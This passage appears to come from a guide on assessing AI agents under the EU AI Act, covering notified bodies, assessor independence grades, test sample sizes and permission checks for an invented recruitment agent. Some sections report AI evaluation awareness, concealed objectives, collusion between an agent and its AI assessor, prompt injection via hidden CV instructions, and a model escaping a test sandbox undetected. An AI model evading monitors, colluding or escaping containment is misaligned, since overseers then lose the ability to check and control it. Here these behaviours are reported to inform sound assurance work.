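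Very few bodies, and possibly none, had been through this process by late 2026. In November 2025, RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, quoted a conference speaker as saying that the Act had no notified bodies yet. In March 2026, BSI (2026), the British standards and certification organisation, announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess biometric AI systems. The testing company DEKRA described itself as the first to hold such an accreditation. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but a member state still has to designate it. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures to start in early 2027 at the earliest, after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules. Because this is a forecast from one sector, a provider that needs a notified body should check the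 list that the Commission must publish under Article 35 of the Act.

Much of the delay came from national governments. In November 2025, Hanane Taidi, head of the assessment industry's association TIC Council, said that many member states had missed the August deadline to name their authorities (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Until they did, nobody could notify an assessment body. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after that deadline (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The European Union acknowledged in the recitals to its 2026 amendments that the national frameworks for conformity assessment were late.

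The shortage also reflects hesitation among the existing bodies. RAPS reported from a conference panel that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested in designation under the Act. By October 2025, Team-NB had told the Commission that it was concerned about capacity, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*. The proposed amendments would have let a body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law allowed it. BSI pointed out in a position paper that the Medical Devices Regulation has no such option.

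The late European standards make the problem worse because, until they are available, providers of biometric systems cannot avoid the notified-body procedure.

### Should providers assess themselves?

Developers know which tools an agent can call, which tests it recently failed and which workarounds are undocumented. An outsider might need weeks to learn this. Developers can also repeat a check on the day they change the system, which matters for an agent that changes often. And they have a reason to be careful, because the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by signing the EU declaration of conformity.

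Hiring an outsider does not remove that responsibility. *Euro Convergence* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a conference where somebody asked who is liable if a manufacturer's AI-written documents contain an error, a notified body misses it and the product causes harm. Tom Patten of the French notified body GMED answered that manufacturers are responsible for the accuracy of their own documentation. Jacobs and colleagues add that passing a conformity assessment doesn't protect a provider from product liability.

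The main objection to self-assessment is that people who overlooked a risk while building a system are likely to overlook it again when they assess it. They may also want to launch on time, or report to someone who does. Liability does little to prevent oversights, since signing a declaration doesn't help developers notice risks they don't know to look for. It works better against the pressure to launch, provided that someone outside the company is likely to discover a false declaration.

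The EU procedure has another weakness. Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, whereas a notified body must continue surveillance of a quality management system after approving it. They consider a one-time examination inconclusive for AI that continues to learn or whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Defenders of self-assessment can fairly point out that outside assessors have commercial interests too. Critics of the Act have long objected that it entrusts assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. But internal assessors face more pressure to pass a system. An outside firm that fails a client may lose one customer, and an accredited firm that passes everybody risks its accreditation. An internal assessor who fails a system may have to explain the decision to the manager who promised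 the launch date. A sensible compromise is to let developers gather much of the evidence and have someone else decide what it proves.

### Grading independence

Rules usually treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationship to the company. The UK government's AI risk toolkit of September 2026 calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but does not specify how independent they should be.

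Ghanem and Al-Bander, also writing in September 2026, propose grading the principal, the substrate and the evidence, each from 0 to 3. The principal is whoever controls the assessor. The substrate is the technical components a system depends on, including its model, tools and guardrails (filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs). The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

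| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the operator or supplier can edit |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the assessed company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
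| 3 | An assessor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed checks that others can reproduce; separate route to the data | Records from a protected computing environment, so that fabrication at the source also shows |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this by imagining someone who wants an undeserved good result and can get it by compromising any one of the three. An assessor under the company's control will approve anything, one built on the same model as the agent will miss what the agent misses, and altered records can support any conclusion. An assessor appointed by a regulator therefore gets grade 0 if it uses the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account.

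Two rules prevent inflated grades. If either side will not disclose its model and other components, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. The evidence grade equals the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on.

The scheme places notified bodies at grade 3 for their principal, but this seems too generous. Under Annex VII the provider usually chooses the notified body and pays its fee, which fits grade 2 better. Public designation and supervision make a notified body more independent than an ordinary consultancy, but the scale has no grade for that.

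People and simple programs can score well on substrate. A person who repeats a check by hand shares no model with the agent, so that check gets grade 3. A short script that compares two lists can also get grade 3 if it does not read its data through the agent's connection.

The grades do not show whether a genuine record is complete. One verification company that tried the scheme on its own register of 3,413 web addresses had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the reading finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

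### Why nine AI judges can amount to two

If a company adds more AI assessors to make up for a weak substrate grade, the benefit depends on how often the assessors make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of *n* assessors misses a fault with probability *p*, and the misses of any two have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each result then has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the sum is *n* variances plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

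*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

For independent assessors, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of assessors:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, nine assessors count as nine. With ρ = 1, they count as one.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli of nine AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. The judges came from seven model families but provided only about two independent votes. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 2 = 9 / (1 + 8ρ), so the correlation ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

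Kohli's judges graded text, so the correlation among AI assessors of agents may be higher or lower. People also make correlated mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Using a different vendor's model, or a person, reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them.

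### What the model implies for an internal audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander test their scheme on a hypothetical purchasing agent that compares orders, invoices and deliveries. They consider four faults:

- a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that makes the agent suppress a warning
- a duplicate invoice with altered payment details
- an operator's rewriting of the log
- secret coordination between the agent and an AI assessor

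For each fault the agent missed, they multiply the probability that the assessor catches it by the probability that the assessor then reports it. If the records could not reveal the fault, the result is zero.

In one configuration that looks like a respectable internal audit, a real audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads ordinary logs. For this case, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that the team reports 60% of what its agent finds.

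The shared causes make both agents miss 9% of all faults. Separate mistakes add about 0.01 percentage points, for a total of 9.01%. Of the 10% that the first agent missed, the second therefore misses about 90.1% and catches 9.9%. Multiplying 9.9% by the 60% reporting rate gives 5.9% for the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice. The figure is 0% for the rewritten log and the secret coordination, under the model's assumption that editable logs cannot reveal them.

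| Configuration | Principal, substrate, evidence | Overall grade | Average over four faults | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Internal audit, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator-appointed, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 46.5% | 0.0% |
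| Internal audit, different technology, best evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk systems | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, different technology, best evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Regulator-appointed, different technology, best evidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

These percentages are calculated, not measured. They follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander declared, and nobody has yet tested them by planting faults in real agents. If the shared-cause figure varies between 80% and 95% and the reporting rate between 40% and 80%, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros depend on the assumption about editable logs but not on those two values. The calculation has no penalty for false alarms. It also leaves out any testing that the human team does itself, so it is of little use for judging a competent internal team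 that examines the agent directly.

The table also shows a problem with using only the lowest grade. The internal audit with different technology has grade 1 but does better in the worst case than the proposed minimum for high-risk systems, which has grade 2. Two audits with grade 1 can differ by more than 50 percentage points. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this problem and require assessors to publish all three grades. They call their minimum levels placeholders.

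The model is more useful for deciding what to improve first. When every grade starts at 1, a more independent assessor or different technology does not improve the worst case, because the records still cannot show two of the faults. Better evidence raises the worst case by 17.4 points. A company with editable logs should therefore fix them before paying extra for a more prestigious assessor.

### AI tools and the signature

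Assessors already use AI themselves. At the conference Al-Faruque covered, Sebastian Fischer of the German notified body TÜV SÜD described an internal system that checks whether files are complete, compares passages for consistency and recognises references to standards. GMED is considering similar uses but first wants to settle how to protect manufacturers' data. These tasks suit AI because a person can check the answers against the documents.

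Fischer said that people must decide whether a system conforms, and must do so from the actual documentation, not an AI summary. Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who chaired the panel, noted that the law on notified bodies is based on people's qualifications. He nevertheless imagined a future in which the AI systems of manufacturers and notified bodies sign off on simpler matters between themselves and pass only the harder ones to people.

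Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading scheme gives a substrate grade of 0 to a model that audits invoices drafted by its own model family, partly because models tend to rate text like their own more highly. A model that reviews technical documentation drafted by its own family would pose the same risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander allow AI to suggest hypotheses and gather evidence in any audit, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must issue it.

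Customers and regulators can question a named signatory, who, unlike an AI tool, has a professional reputation or a job to lose. But the signature gives little assurance if the signatory has read only the tool's summary. The assessor should record which tools and versions it used, and the signatory should personally check the evidence for the most serious conclusions. Firms may not do this unprompted. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review of the six largest UK audit firms, in which the regulator found no formal monitoring of how automated tools affected audit quality.

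### An assessor for the recruitment agent

The invented recruitment agent does not need a notified body, so the shortage does not delay its assessment. The provider's own staff could do all the work under internal control.

A paid outside firm is still the better choice here. The agent proposes 900 rejections a month, and the assessor must judge whether two recruiters really consider them. Internal assessors would be judging their colleagues, perhaps on behalf of the manager who introduced the agent. The developers should explain the system and supply evidence, while the provider remains responsible for the EU declaration.

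The firm must not have built or configured the agent, and its fee should not depend on the result. The contract should give the firm read access to the live permission settings so that it can compare the 14 permissions the agent holds with the 9 in the documentation, which it can do without AI. If the firm uses AI for other work, such as reviewing samples of applications, the model and tools should come from a different vendor from the agent's.

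By these criteria, the hypothetical assessment would get grade 2 for its principal and at least grade 2 for its substrate. But if the company's administrators can edit the agent's logs, the evidence grade is 1, and so is the overall grade. Tamper-evident logging would raise the evidence grade for future records, but not for those already collected. The assessment firm should publish all three grades, and its lead assessor should sign the report by name.

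If the company cannot afford an outside firm, it should appoint someone who works in neither development nor recruitment and does not report to the manager in charge of the agent. That person can compare the permissions by hand and reread a sample of rejected applications without seeing the agent's ranking.

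## Turning requirements into checks and weighing the evidence

An assessor with a scope and a contract still can't start testing, because most requirements are too general to test a system against directly. Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. One assessor might check staff training and another might look for a stop button, and both could report that the system conforms.

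*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review by Kosenkov and colleagues of research on regulatory compliance in software. Of the 255 studies that reported a challenge, 96 reported that the regulations were abstract.

### Splitting a requirement into claims

The assessor first breaks the requirement into claims that can each be true or false on their own. For example, "The recruiters can understand and override the agent's proposals" contains two claims, since a recruiter may be able to cancel a proposal without understanding it. If the assessor checks them together and the system meets only one, the result will not show which.

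Each claim then needs a method, an evidence source, a pass criterion and a person responsible for carrying out the check. The pass criterion causes the most trouble, and the assessor should write it down before seeing any results. Without a limit set in advance, an assessor who sees the agent take four seconds to stop may be inclined to decide that four seconds is fast enough.

*MARLA* (2026), a proposal for organising what regulators learn from assessments, says that translating requirements into checks takes legal expertise, technical expertise and knowledge of the field where the system operates. For a recruitment agent, a lawyer can explain what "override" means in the Act, an engineer knows at which point a rejection letter leaves the system, and a recruiter knows how hard it is to win back an applicant who has received one. *MARLA* also warns that if every company makes its own translation,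 nobody can compare the results.

Lists of questions are a common halfway stage between requirements and checks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns articles of the Act into numbered questions for recruitment systems. One question is what information is available about a third party's general-purpose model and how the provider uses it in risk management. Such questions are a good way to start a conversation, but an assessor still has to decide which answers would be unacceptable.

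### A mapping for the AI Act

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) groups the Act's obligations for high-risk systems into 11 requirements. Seven follow the principles in the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, and the other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper divides the 11 requirements into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 verification activities.

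Every activity has a source, such as an ISO/IEC standard or the audit manual of ISACA, an association of IT auditors. Buscemi and colleagues use research papers where standards and guidance don't cover technical checks in enough detail. Each activity is also labelled by type and target. The type is either a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

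| Requirement | Sub-requirements | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 4 | 0 |
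| Risk management | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 53 | 13 |

*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) describes two projects that take a different approach. COMPL-AI translates the Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 benchmarks for language models, and Singapore's AI Verify combines automated tests with checks of governance processes. A benchmark suite is easier to run and compare, but an assessor cannot learn from it whether anyone in the company has the authority to switch the system off.

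#### One requirement, from the law to the check

In the mapping, Article 14 becomes the requirement "human agency and oversight". One of its sub-requirements is a human in the loop, and the first activity under that is manual override, which means confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time during operation. Buscemi and colleagues label this activity a control that targets processes and the final product.

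The label is questionable. A procedure that gives recruiters the right to override the agent is a control, but the only convincing way to confirm that they can override it is to have one of them try. An assessor who followed the label literally could pass the system after only reading the procedure.

Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to software from the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. In their entry for manual override, they write that engineers and operators can override the software's decisions and relabel data "during development". The activity concerns override during operation, which this evidence does not cover. Other entries mix completed work, such as a stress test with heavy simulated traffic, with instructions for future work, such as making sure that a fallback mode exists. The case shows how to organise an assessment,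 but a reader who took it for a completed one would credit Scania with safeguards that may still be only plans.

The mapping does not set pass thresholds or sample sizes, and Buscemi and colleagues describe it as non-prescriptive. The assessor has to finish the job. For the invented recruitment agent, the override activity could lead to these checks:

| Claim | Method | Evidence source | Pass criterion | Person responsible |
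|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter can cancel a proposed rejection | Live test | Test copy of the agent | No letter goes out after any cancellation | Technical assessor |
| A recruiter can stop the agent while it is booking interviews | Live test | Test copy of the agent | All activity ends in under a second | Technical assessor |
| The agent cannot send a rejection without approval | Configuration inspection | Live access settings | No route to the applicant that bypasses approval | Technical assessor |
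| Both recruiters know how to override and stop the agent | Interview with demonstration | The two recruiters | Each does both without help | Lead assessor |
| Last month's rejections all had approval first | Comparison of times | Approval and email records | No letter predates its approval | Lead assessor |

The one-second limit comes from the Agentic Trust Framework, and Article 14 of the Act gives no figure. An assessor who borrows a threshold like this should record its source, because an agent that took two seconds would fail the framework's requirement without necessarily breaching the Act.

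Buscemi and colleagues write that the 11 requirements in their mapping add nothing to the regulation, but some of the activities listed under those requirements do. One is to check for an independent ethics committee or officer, for which they cite a UNESCO recommendation, and another is to check whether users can switch AI functions on and off. The Act requires neither of high-risk systems in general. The mapping also places the duty to keep automatic logs in Article 18, but it is in Article 19 of the final text. Assessors can most safely use the mapping as a list of candidate checks, tracing each one back to the wording of the law before recording a failure.

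### What each kind of evidence can support

The checks above use several kinds of evidence because they test different kinds of claims. An approval procedure in a staff handbook proves that the company made a rule, but it is poor evidence that anyone followed the rule on a particular occasion.

| Evidence | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the organisation has decided, and who is meant to do it | Whether anyone does it |
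| Interviews | What people understand and how they describe their work | What they do under pressure |
| Configuration inspection | What the settings allow at the time of inspection | Earlier settings, and whether the system enforces them |
| Live tests | How the system behaves in the cases tested | Other cases, and behaviour outside the test |
| Operating records | What happened in real use | Situations that have not arisen, and anything nobody logged |

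The best kind of evidence depends on the claim. Operating records are usually more persuasive than documents, but a company that has never needed its emergency stop has no records of using it, so the assessor has to run a test. Interviews are weak evidence that people follow a procedure, but they are often the quickest way to discover that people don't. If a recruiter in the invented company mentions that a colleague approves proposals from a shared login on Fridays, the assessor can request the approval records for that login on those days.

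Two weak pieces of evidence can be strong together if they cover each other's gaps. For example, a setting that blocks unapproved rejection letters could fail because of a software fault. An assessor can find out whether the block has failed completely by trying to send one unapproved letter, and can check the settings to see whether the same block applies to every vacancy.

When evidence conflicts, the assessor can usually decide which piece counts from the wording of the claim. Suppose both recruiters say they approve every rejection, but the records show three letters sent before approval. The claim that all rejections had prior approval fails on those records, even if the recruiters are honest. The assessor still has to check whether the two systems' clocks agree, since a difference of a few minutes could produce the same pattern.

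### Machine-readable evidence

Much compliance evidence consists of reports that someone writes by hand, separately from the code. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) complain that these reports may be six months old by the time an auditor asks for them. They propose generating the evidence automatically while a developer trains the model.

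Cilla Ugarte and colleagues use OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which the US standards institute NIST developed for cybersecurity. An OSCAL file lists controls in a form that software can read, and related files hold the assessment plan, the results and the remedies for failures. The researchers add 16 properties for AI. Some define the check, including its metric, comparison and threshold. Others record why the threshold is defensible, when the check should run, and whether a failure should produce a log entry, a warning or a halt.

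Another group of properties connects each check to the decisions behind it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues illustrate this with a credit model whose disparate impact ratio is 0.65, below the threshold of 0.80. The ratio is the approval rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful one. For instance, if a bank approved 26% of women and 40% of men, the ratio would be 0.65.

| Link in the chain | Entry in the credit example |
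|---|---|
| Policy | The "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines |
| Objective | Make credit decisions without discrimination |
| Risk | Gender discrimination in credit approval |
| Treatment | Reweight the training data by group |
| Control | Disparate impact ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Result | 0.65, so the control is not satisfied |

With these links, an assessor who sees the failure can find the remedy that did not work and the risk it was meant to reduce. The assessor can also start from the risks and find any with no control attached, which the company has written down but never checked.

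#### What the credit test found

The 0.65 is only an illustration. In the actual test, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues trained a simple credit model on a public German dataset of 1,000 applicants and ran five checks. Before training, the data passed on class balance and on gender, with a ratio of 0.818, but failed on age, with a ratio of 0.286 against a threshold of 0.50. After training with reweighted data, the model passed on accuracy, at 79.5%, and on gender, where the difference between the groups' rates was 0.012 against a limit of 0.10. The age problem remained because the reweighting targeted only gender, and the software automatically opened a remediation item for it.

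Before training, the gender result passed the 0.80 threshold at 0.818. But the software also reported "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not explain the difference, so an assessor who received this file should ask for the calculation before accepting the pass.

The choice of outcome can cause such confusion. Suppose the invented recruitment agent ranks 600 applicants from each of two groups, and that 180 from the first group and 120 from the second avoid a proposed rejection. Their success rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the check fails. But if somebody calculates the ratio from the rejection rates in the same data, 70% and 80%, it is 0.875 and the check passes. The pass criterion must therefore state which outcome the ratio uses as well as the threshold.

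The threshold also needs its own justification. The four-fifths rule comes from US guidance, and the AI Act contains no such number. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues provide a field for the reason behind each threshold, which is one of the best features of their format, but they don't explain why they accept a much lower ratio for age than for gender.

#### What the format leaves out

Machine-readable evidence makes it easy to repeat a calculation and see which version of the data was used, because the software records digital fingerprints of the data and the model. But it cannot show that the metric was the right one. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for checking information, likewise says that software can prove that a precisely stated technical duty is met, but that organisational and human evidence has to come from elsewhere.

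Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested only the credit model and a medical imaging system, so their results provide little evidence about language models or agents. Their software also doesn't cover organisational duties such as quality management. The lead author founded the company that maintains it, although the code is open for others to check. The format would suit the recruitment agent's fairness ratio and the comparison of permissions, but a person would still need to take notes on the interviews with recruiters.

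### How many test cases are enough

An assessor may need to check a setting only once, but checks on behaviour need repeating because an agent that handles one application correctly may fail on the next. For example, to find out how often the hypothetical agent proposes rejecting someone who meets all the job's stated requirements, the assessor could take a random sample of applications from real use.

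Call the true failure rate *p*. The chance that one random case shows no failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases all show none is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The assessor wants enough cases that a clean result would be unlikely, with a chance of only 5%, if the failure rate were really as high as *p*:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

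*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, which rounds up to 59 cases. For 1%, it is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation.

If the assessor decided in advance to tolerate one failure, the sample has to be larger:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with at most one failure |
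|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

After 59 cases without a failure, the assessor may say only that a failure rate of 5% or more is implausible, since it would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. The agent could still fail in 4% of cases. With 900 proposed rejections a month, a rate just under 5% could mean 44 wrong proposals. For decisions about people's jobs, 299 cases is therefore a more sensible minimum. The same arithmetic applies to samples of decision records.

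Several assumptions lie behind these figures, and in practice they often fail.

The cases must be a random sample of the work that the claim covers. If the developers write all fifty-nine applications themselves, the test shows how the agent handles the kinds of application they thought of. Random sampling also misses rare attacks. If the agent obeys instructions hidden in a CV, but no CV in the sample contains any, the test will find no failures even though an attacker could trigger one every time. Deliberate attempts to break the system are better for finding such failures, but they do not measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

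The cases must also be independent. Suppose the assessor takes six applications from each of ten vacancies, and mistakes within a vacancy are correlated at 0.5 because the agent misread the job description. The formula used earlier for correlated AI judges gives an effective sample of 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 17. Seventeen cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 16%.

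The reviewer has to be able to recognise failures. If a reviewer notices only four in five wrong proposals, ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 74 clean cases. The assessor also has to fix the sample size beforehand and report every attempt. If a team keeps drawing new samples of 59 until one is clean, it has a 22% chance of getting a clean sample within five tries, even if the agent fails 5% of the time.

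Finally, the agent must stay the same, and it must behave in real use as it did in the test. If the model changes, a new sample solves the problem, but a difference between test behavior and real behavior is harder to deal with.

### What behavioural tests cannot show

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't take steps towards escaping human control. A model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test record as a model without one. Adding test cases does not help, because the observed failure rate is zero for both.

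They accept that behavioural tests are enough to check limits on bias and specified kinds of robustness, and to show that a capability is present. They object only to using these tests to show that something hidden is absent.

#### The access needed and the access available

To measure the problem, Seth and Sankarapu use five levels of access to an AI system, which they take from earlier work by Casper and colleagues:

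- behavioural: the assessor sends inputs and sees outputs
- outside-the-box: the assessor also reads documentation
- grey-box: the assessor sees some of the model's internal calculations or logs
- white-box: the assessor has the full model, its training data and its training process
- state-embedded: a government body uses legal powers to obtain privileged access

For each of 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks, the paper compares the access that its evidence requires with the access that independent evaluators routinely obtained under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. It calls the difference the audit gap. A green rating means there is no gap, amber means better access arrangements could close it, and red means verification would need access that evaluators do not have at scale. Singapore's AI Verify is part green and part amber. The AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose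 models are amber. California's law on frontier models, SB-53, is red, and so is the entry for Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the AI Act, which apply to high-risk systems like the recruitment agent.

That last rating is open to doubt. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text, and this was not one of them. They criticize Article 14 because it requires that overseers can "correctly interpret" the system's output, which they think requires knowing what happens inside the model. But the phrase can also be read more modestly, as requiring that overseers draw the right conclusions from the output. An assessor could test this by showing recruiters a set of rankings, some with known errors. The test would cover part of what Article 14 requires, though it would not explain the model's internal workings.

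The colours also involve more judgement than the definition suggests. Seth and Sankarapu list the same access level, behavioural plus documentation, for the general-purpose model rules and SB-53, but colour them differently because they think SB-53's claims are harder to verify with that access. They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative. Their argument about hidden properties does not depend on the colours and is much harder to dispute.

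Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept from the model's internal activity. In a study they cite by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not mature enough to close the gap alone. Most conformance assessments today also cannot use these methods, because a company that rents a model through an online service has no access to its internal activity, and neither does an assessor working for that company.

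#### Models that suspect a test

The concern would matter less if models could not tell a test from real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety work when placed in simulated jobs as research assistants. They separately measured whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment.

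The institute's newer results are more worrying. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

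A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not mean that behaviour changed in 96% of runs. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates awareness of a test from its effect on behaviour and criticises Anthropic for publishing little about the effect. Anthropic did report that the model's internal activity appeared to connect awareness of a test with a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither percentage shows whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

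Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless until release, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining prepared tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

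An assessor of a recruitment agent can use part of this approach by comparing test results with operating records. If the agent proposed rejecting qualified applicants in 1% of test cases but in 6% of similar real cases, the test was not representative. The cause might be evaluation awareness or tidier CVs in the test set. Either way, the assessor should not use the 1% figure. Similar rates would be reassuring about ordinary errors, but not about a harmful action the agent would take only in rare circumstances.

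### Requirements that do not depend on the model's intentions

Seth and Sankarapu's argument can be answered for most conformance work, because many governance requirements concern permissions, records and duties, which an assessor can inspect directly. In the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues, 53 of the 66 activities are controls. Whether a company has named a person to authorise changes, for instance, does not depend on what the model has learned to conceal.

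Permissions are especially valuable because they can limit harm even if the model has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a related approach called AI control, in which developers design safeguards on the assumption that the model may be misaligned. They point out that this approach bounds the risk as long as the safeguards hold, but leaves the model's own properties unknown. An employer using a recruitment agent often needs that bound on risk rather than knowledge of the model's properties.

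However, the safeguards have to work. In another of the AI Security Institute's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The institute was also testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. Even so, an assessor should not assume that a restriction works because it appears on a settings page, or that nothing happened because the activity log is clean.

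Inspection also does not reveal harm that the permissions allow. An agent with exactly the right access can still rank applicants unfairly or write summaries that mislead the recruiters. Tests can measure unfair ranking well, and Seth and Sankarapu consider them sufficient for assessing bias. Deliberately misleading summaries are harder to test for, because the agent might write them only when no one seems to be checking.

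The reply therefore holds for most of the requirements in a typical standard, but counting requirements doesn't measure how much harm each one prevents. A single claim about deception may matter more than twenty about document control. Such claims are central for the most capable models, and for those models Seth and Sankarapu are right that passing behavioural tests should not count as proof.

For the invented agent, the assessor can often avoid the problem by rewording the claim. The available evidence can't establish that "the agent will never try to bypass approval", but the assessor can check that "the agent's account cannot send a rejection without an approval code" by inspecting the settings, then signing in with the agent's credentials and trying to send a letter without a code. The model takes no part in this test, so its ability to recognise tests can't affect the result.

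## Checking roles and permissions

Assessors check roles first among the things they can inspect directly, because someone must justify each permission and be able to withdraw it.

### The responsibility table

The assessor reads the contracts, job descriptions and operating procedures, and lists each task involved in running the system beside the person or company the documents name for it. The assessor then interviews the people involved and records who does each task in practice. Separate interviews are best, because people in a group tend to adopt the most senior person's answer.

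Several people can share a task, but only one should answer for the result. If two people answer for it, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem. The table should give names as well as job titles, because a title stays in the documents even when nobody holds the post.

For the invented recruitment agent, part of the table might look like this:

| Task | According to the documents | According to interviews |
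|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Head of recruitment | The engineer on call |
| Approve a change to the prompts | Head of IT | Whoever edits them |
| Approve a new permission | Head of IT | Head of IT |
| Answer for a wrongful rejection | Nobody | "The supplier, probably" |

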